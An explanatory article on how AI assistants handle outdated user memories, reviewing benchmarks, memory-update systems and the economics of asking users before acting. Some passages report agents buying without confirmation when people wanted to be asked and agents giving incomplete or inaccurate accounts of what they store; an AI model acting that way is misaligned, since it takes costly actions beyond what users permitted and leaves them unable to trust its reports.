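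In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash with extended reasoning turned off. The model detected 75.4% of changes with their memory system and 72.1% with their own version of CUPMem. Gemini 3.1 Pro already averaged 80.5% on detecting changes.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the propagated conflicts into a task for a team of agents, in which one agent leaves and returns after things have changed. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% with an ordinary memory and 88.8% with a check on which memories were still valid. Qwen3.5-122B scored 28.3% without the check and 52.3% with it, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the check. These scores can't be compared with the original ones because the task is different.

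Neither benchmark seems to have scores for the strongest models of late 2026. The 55.2% on STALE is for models from early in the year and may well understate what the best current models can do. The latest PersonaMem-v3 results still appear to be those from August.

### From a poor suggestion to a wrong purchase

The mildest harm is an irrelevant suggestion, such as cruise tips for someone who decided against a cruise weeks ago. The user loses a few seconds and perhaps some confidence in the assistant. This is also the best-measured harm, since PersonaMem-v3's rates of 25.7% to 51.4% are for suggestions of this kind.

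Bad practical advice can waste money or time. In one example from the STALE benchmark, a user who had complained of coastal damp later described sweeping red grit off stucco and watering desert plants. When asked what to prioritise around the house in the current climate, the assistant recommended sealing the windows against moisture. The benchmark measures how often assistants give such answers, but not what happens to people who follow them.

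Advice that overlooks a new illness or injury could be dangerous. STALE includes injuries, allergies and chronic conditions among its topics, but Chao and colleagues give no separate scores for them, so how often assistants miss health changes is unknown. Someone with a leg in plaster will reject a cycling route at once, but the error is harder to spot in a meal plan that ignores a recent diagnosis, because the plan need not mention the old assumption. Sun and He found that even language models assigned to look for outdated assumptions often missed them in open-ended requests, where answers usually left the assumption unstated. The models caught only 6% to 38% of outdated assumptions in those requests, compared with 44% to 100% when the question asked about the old state or took it for granted. A user who reads an answer to an open-ended request quickly may also miss the assumption.

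The problem is most serious when an agent acts on its own. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent plans a review meeting for 3pm on Friday because the user is free that afternoon. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. The agent may correct its record of the user's availability and still book the meeting, because nobody has told it that the meeting depended on that record. The same could happen with a hotel booking, a repeat order for food the user can no longer eat, or a message accepting an invitation on the user's behalf. Such actions can cost money or involve other people before the user notices.

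There is little evidence on the harm assistants cause by acting on outdated models of their users. Wang and colleagues wrote 36 of their 50 test cases to include consequences for actions, but they left out the results because their records were incomplete. *When Does Memory Help?* comes closest to a direct measurement, with 25 episodes in which agents had the right value but didn't act on it. It also fed outdated records to several memory systems in one type of task, and the harm was statistically reliable for only one system. Losses from real purchases or messages based on an expired preference can so far only be inferred from these tests.

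A stale memory can be worse than none, as in the matching-pennies example. In *TEPA* (2026), after the facts were completely reversed, an agent that couldn't revoke its old memories did worse than one with no memory.

### Where users differ from opponents

A user normally wants the assistant to succeed, unlike the opponent in matching pennies, and both lose when the assistant's model of the user is wrong. Users don't normally fake preferences to punish the assistant later for acting on them. An assistant therefore mostly doesn't need the protections used in poker against a deceiver who waits for the agent to commit itself, and if it treated every user as such a deceiver, it would lose much of the benefit of knowing them.

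An assistant can also ask the user, for example, whether they are cycling again, and the answer will usually be honest and settle the matter. An agent facing a Bully has to risk a point on a probe instead. Users can also correct the model unprompted if they can read it, which Jiang and colleagues count as an advantage of written profiles.

But the assistant has to suspect a change before it knows what to ask, and current agents are poor at this. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, agents had to decide whether the user was about to make a mistake, for instance when the user asks about train tickets to Newark but the calendar shows a flight from JFK airport in New York. The agents scored between 8% and 13%.

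In other ways the assistant's position is harder than a player's. A player sees a move every round and can add up the evidence, whereas the assistant may get only a single remark about a broken leg. That remark can be conclusive, but only if the assistant knows how a broken leg affects a commute. Methods such as CUSUM suit streams of clicks much better than conversation. The player also learns its payoff, but the assistant may not find out that its advice was bad, because the user may just close the window.

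The assistant also has no fallback as dependable as the coin toss. It can ignore its model of the user and give the answer that would suit most people, which is usually fine for a question about tax law or grammar. But a standard list of ways to get to work may begin with walking to the station, which is unsuitable for someone with a broken leg.

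## Revising a user model and acting while it is in doubt

To deal with a changing user, an assistant needs both to revise its stored model when new evidence arrives and to act more carefully when a request depends on an entry that may be stale. It needs to do both because a few remarks are often not enough to show whether an old entry still holds.

### Comparing recent behaviour with older behaviour

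Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, apply a simple change detector to conversation. After each turn, their module scores the user's apparent preferences for tone, response length, emotion, information density and formality. For each numerical score p(t), it keeps two averages. One is the plain average of the last W turns:

SW(t) = [p(t − W + 1) + … + p(t)] / W

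The other is an exponential average, in which old turns fade gradually at a rate set by β, a number between 0 and 1:

EMA(t) = β × EMA(t − 1) + (1 − β) × p(t)

A weighted mix of the two becomes an instruction to the assistant, such as a request for brief answers. The distance between them is the sign of a change. The module divides it by the usual variation:

C(t) = |SW(t) − EMA(t)| / (ε + √(Var(SW) + Var(EMA)))

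The small constant ε prevents division by zero. When C passes a threshold, the system can rewrite its instructions or reorganise its memory.

Suppose a user has long preferred brief answers (a score of 0.2), then asks for detail (0.8) for three turns and goes back to brevity. With W at 3 and β at 0.9, the averages change as follows.

| Turn | Score | Average of last three | Exponential average | Gap |
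|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

If the usual variation is 0.1 and the threshold 2.5, the alarm comes at turn 2. A lasting change in taste would have produced the same numbers by then, so the detector can't distinguish it from a passing mood. The same problem arises in Sun and colleagues' example, where a user who enjoys short jokes says "Actually, I have a serious task now", and the module treats this as a shift in preference. That is harmless if it affects only the next few replies, but not if the system rewrites the long-term profile in response.

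The module also measures length and density from the assistant's own replies, so if the assistant starts writing longer answers, the module could record a growing preference for long answers that the user doesn't have.

In one comparison, removing the detector lowered the average score on questions about time from 22.35 to 16.24. But those questions test the assistant's recall of past conversations, so the result doesn't show whether the detector catches real changes of preference. *PreCoMem* (2026) argues that existing update triggers cannot reliably separate lasting drift from passing noise.

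The user's wording can sometimes show whether a change is temporary or lasting when the averages can't. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant that stores conditions on a task separately from facts about the user. If someone who usually spends forty dollars says "only sixty tonight", the sixty applies to tonight's order and the forty stays in the profile. A decision model scores whether the user has stated a lasting fact or asked the assistant to remember one, and the assistant adds the fact to the profile only if the score is at least 0.8. It replaces a saved fact only when the user explicitly corrects it. This prevents overreactions but would miss the changes in the STALE benchmark, where users never say that an old fact has expired.

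### Reviewing old entries when new evidence arrives

CUPMem, the prototype by Chao and colleagues, checks for such unannounced changes after each conversation. It files every entry under one of ten areas of life, such as health or transport. When the cyclist mentions a broken leg, CUPMem records the injury under health. It then uses a language model to identify which other areas the injury might affect, and retrieves the entry about cycling to work. It also searches the rest of the memory for a limited number of entries this step may have missed.

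The model marks each entry it finds as keep, stale, replace or unknown. "Unknown" suits the cyclist's entry, because a broken leg rules out cycling without revealing how the user now gets to work. CUPMem keeps stale entries as history, so the assistant can still say how the user commuted before, but the assistant may base new advice only on active entries. If a request assumes something stale or unknown, the system blocks that assumption.

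With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, CUPMem raised the overall STALE score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It noticed about 90% of changes and resisted outdated premises in 78% of direct conflicts and 75% of propagated ones. But it acted on the new state in only 32% of direct cases and 43% of propagated ones, compared with 71% and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system. CUPMem's overall score is higher than Gemini's only because it resisted outdated premises more often. Averaged across noticing changes and acting on them, CUPMem scored 64% and Gemini 72%. Blocking an old assumption seems easier than working out what to recommend instead, at least for a weak base model.

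Every STALE scenario contains a change, so the benchmark can't measure how often CUPMem retires an entry that is still valid. An assistant that treated every old fact as outdated would do very well at noticing changes. CUPMem also depends on its fixed list of areas, and it cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

### Storing changes and beliefs instead of remarks

Two systems from November 2026 change what the memory contains. *TRANSMEM* (2026) stores each change as a record with the old preference, the new one, the reason and the date. For example, a record might show that a user who liked quick workouts alone came to prefer long outings with others after joining a hiking group. The answering model can then identify the current preference from the record.

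TransMem collects messages in a buffer when they fit a known topic but mention new people, things or conditions. Once the buffer is full, a language model compares its contents with older facts and records any changes. Waiting reduces false alarms from single remarks, but it could delay recording a change when one remark is conclusive by itself, such as the one about the broken leg.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on PersonaMem, an earlier version of the PersonaMem-v3 benchmark.

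| Model and length of history | TransMem | Best other memory system |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 32,000 tokens | 56.8 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 32,000 tokens | 69.3 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, 128,000 tokens | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 128,000 tokens | 64.7 | 61.6 |

TransMem had the best overall score in every setting, but not because it was better at identifying the user's latest preference. On the 689 questions that tested this in the longer histories, it scored 69.2% with the larger model, while a rival system, Zep, scored 70.5%. With the smaller model, it was level with plain text retrieval. With that model and the longer histories, the change records helped most on questions about applying preferences to a new situation, facts the user had shared, or why a preference had changed.

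*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaces quotations from the user with statements of what the assistant believes. Each record has a claim, the evidence for it, the situations in which it applies, and a status of active, superseded or retracted. An order of oat milk for one delivery can then stay on record without influencing every later order. For each request, a trained model writes a fresh set containing only the relevant records.

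On PersonaMem-v2, agents using these records answered 53.7% of questions correctly with Qwen3.5-397B as the underlying model and 48.4% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The best other memory systems reached 48.9% and 43.8%. Agents given the full history scored higher (56.9% and 52.7%) but needed about sixty times as many tokens. Most of HabitusMem's advantage came from learning to write records for the current request. The labels for evidence, situation and status added less than two percentage points.

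VitaBench 2.0 tests whether agents can complete orders and bookings that depend on the user's preferences. With HabitusMem, the agents succeeded in all four attempts on only about 13% of tasks, slightly more than with the full history.

In a small set of constructed tests of the labels, both agents answered correctly in nine cases out of ten when the user had replaced one preference with another. When the user had withdrawn a preference without replacing it, the records contained a note of this in all ten cases, but one agent followed the note only once and the other twice. A withdrawal, unlike a replacement, gives the agent nothing else to act on. The "unknown" mark in CUPMem may have the same weakness if the agent reading it isn't forced to respect it.

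### What to do with a doubtful entry

An assistant that doubts an entry has several options besides trusting it. It can treat the entry as unknown and cover both possibilities, for instance by giving one route for a user who is cycling again and another for a user who is not. It can ask the user. It can take a step that is easy to undo, such as putting an item in a shopping basket without paying. Or it can use a default that ignores the profile.

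The default can be much better than a stale profile. In the reversal test in *TEPA*, the agent with no memory succeeded 83.7% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the one that kept its old memories. But a default may also contain a bad assumption, as with the standard list of commuting routes.

The best option depends on the kind of doubt. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, built 541 test cases in which the stored memories conflict and nothing in them shows which applies. In some, the preference depends on the situation. In others, it keeps changing back and forth, or two sources disagree, such as a written insurance policy and a spoken exception to it. They found that fixed rules were not enough, since "trust the newest entry" makes sense for someone who has moved house but not for someone who starts and abandons the same exercise routine every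 few months.

### When asking pays

A simple rule can decide between asking and acting on the entry. Let p be the chance that the entry is stale, H the harm of acting on it if it is, and c the cost of interrupting the user. If the user's answer will settle the matter, asking pays when

p × H > c.

Suppose a user's profile lists steakhouses as a favourite, but recent remarks suggest a 30% chance that the user has stopped eating meat. The user asks for a restaurant suggestion. Rejecting a bad one takes a few seconds, which might be worth $0.20, and answering a question might take time and attention worth $0.50. The expected harm from relying on the profile is 0.3 × $0.20, or $0.06, so the assistant should not ask. Even if the entry were certainly stale, the harm for this one suggestion would be $0.20, which is still less than $0.50. The assistant would do better to suggest a restaurant that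 serves both good steak and good meatless dishes.

Suppose the assistant is about to buy a sofa that fits the living room in its notes, but there is a 5% chance that the user has moved. If the shop doesn't accept returns and the user would lose $800 on a sofa that doesn't fit, the expected harm is $40, which is 80 times the cost of asking. Asking would be worthwhile even if the chance of a move were only one in a thousand. If the shop collects unwanted sofas for free and a return is only $30 worth of trouble for the user, the expected harm is $1.50. The assistant should still ask, but it could skip the question if the chance of a move were below about 1.7%.

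One answer can also serve many later requests. If the user asks for restaurants every week and usually ignores bad suggestions without explaining why, the benefit of asking about diet makes up for the bother after nine suggestions. A cooperative probe in the prisoner's dilemma is likewise more useful when many rounds remain.

The idea of weighing a question by how much its answer would help predates language models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) connects it to work on the value of information from the 1950s and 1960s, and also cites research showing that the burden of an interruption depends on when it comes, so c is not a constant. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds that the user may be able to correct an action afterwards, which lowers the harm of acting and so makes asking first less valuable. OpenAI's published rules for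 its models, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), similarly recommend stating a minor assumption that the user can correct instead of asking about it, and taking more care before actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of reasoning in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask, with gains of up to 1.36 points of utility in high-cost settings. The agents in these tests were unsure because the requests were vague. With an old profile, the assistant also needs an estimate of p, and a model that has missed a change will set it close to zero. Base rates, such as the share of interests that fade within a month, could help with that estimate. An interest that the user hasn't shown for several weeks deserves some doubt even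 without any sign of change.

### How often assistants ask

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that most agents in use that year typically worked through a task from start to finish without stopping to ask questions, then left the user to inspect the result.

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) measured when models buy without asking. They showed sixteen models a product that suited a shopper's profile, then changed one detail at a time, such as the return policy or how much was known about the fit. Fifteen people, imagining themselves as the shopper, judged a set of 270 such cases as "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically". "Confirm first" was their most common answer.

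The models often went ahead when people would have wanted them to ask first, even when the models themselves judged that important information was missing. When the seller had no ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro never went ahead and two Gemini 2.5 models did so in about a quarter of cases, but the models that proceeded most often did so in at least 93%. The instructions partly explain this, since they said the user didn't want to be disturbed unless necessary. The doubt in these tests concerned the product or the seller, not the age of the profile, so the rates don't show how often models would check a stale preference.

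Telling an assistant to ask more questions may not change much. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), prompts that encouraged or discouraged questions changed the number asked by at most 0.3 per task in two fairly small models. An instruction not to bother the user lowered success by 4 percentage points. Telling the models to ask when unsure raised success by 3 and 4 points, but these gains could have been due to chance. Listing the specific things to check before acting raised success more, by 9 and 5 points.

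Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested models on conflicting memories. Even when given all the relevant memories, the models were better at recognising a conflict than at asking a useful question about it or adjusting their advice.

An alternative is to learn each user's limits. Shimizu and colleagues trained a simple program on 30 to 40 of one person's judgements. It predicted that person's remaining judgements with a median score of 0.79 out of 1, better than any combination of model and instructions they tried. But what it learned about clothes shopping did not carry over to hotel bookings, and learned limits can become outdated like any other learned preference.

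### Overreacting and asking too much

An assistant that tries to avoid stale entries can end up discarding good ones. Suppose a user has ordered vegetarian food for a year and then orders a steak. Before the steak, the assistant put the chance that the user had given up vegetarianism at 1%. Vegetarians might order meat for a guest 2% of the time, and someone who has changed might order it 50% of the time, so one steak multiplies the odds of a change by 25. The chance of a change is then still only about 20%, though a second steak would raise it to about 86%. After the first steak, the assistant should keep the vegetarian entry and perhaps mark it as doubtful.

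*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) proposes that a fact the user has confirmed many times should be harder to overwrite than one they mentioned once. A correction from the user should also count for more than a rumour or a false statement the assistant once made. But *DynamicMem* (2026) found that the mechanism that helps a system retain a stable fact often prevents it from adopting a changed one. SimpleMem, a system that repeatedly merges similar memories, lost about 12 percentage points on retaining stated preferences over a long history, because frequent behaviour crowded out preferences the user had stated only once.

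An assistant can also overrule what the user wants now. A system that has marked cycling as stale may object when the cyclist asks for a bike maintenance plan in spring, but it should treat the request as new evidence.

Asking about everything avoids both mistakes but makes the assistant tiresome. A user who has to approve every small step may also start approving without reading, and so miss a mistaken large purchase. One solution is to ask only just before an irreversible action. *Morae* (2025) reproduces a prompt that tells an agent to confirm before purchases, deletions and messages, but not before adding items to a basket. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) describes a memory system that asks for confirmation when a health or financial fact conflicts with an established pattern. For other uncertain replacements, it shows the old and new versions together.

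### Letting users correct the model

Users who can read and edit their profile can correct errors that no detector would find, because they know about changes they have never mentioned. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion agent, recommends letting people edit entries, mark events as completed and remove wrong assumptions. For example, marking a holiday as over takes a second and removes a group of stale suggestions.

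*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains that ChatGPT users can already review, change or delete the facts it stores, both those they asked it to store and those it inferred might be useful. Inferred entries are harder to control, because people don't expect to find them. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), participants asked for direct editing and for entries that expire after a set time. One had to start a new session because the assistant kept changing code to fit their first requirement.

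Asking an assistant to correct its own memory is less reliable than editing the memory directly. *HEAMS* (2026) tested six memory systems with 320 questions about what they had stored, 100 requests to erase something and 164 to change something. The agents' accounts of their memories were not always complete or accurate, and even systems designed for erasing and editing often failed to do it. *HEAMS* therefore recommends a screen where users can see and change individual entries themselves.

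Editing takes effort, and few people are likely to read their profile every month. Showing the relevant entry beside the advice that depends on it would help, since a user who sees "based on your commute by bike" could correct it on the spot. The correction also has to last. A memory like HabitusMem, which rewrites its records from past conversations, could bring back a deleted preference unless it also stores the deletion.
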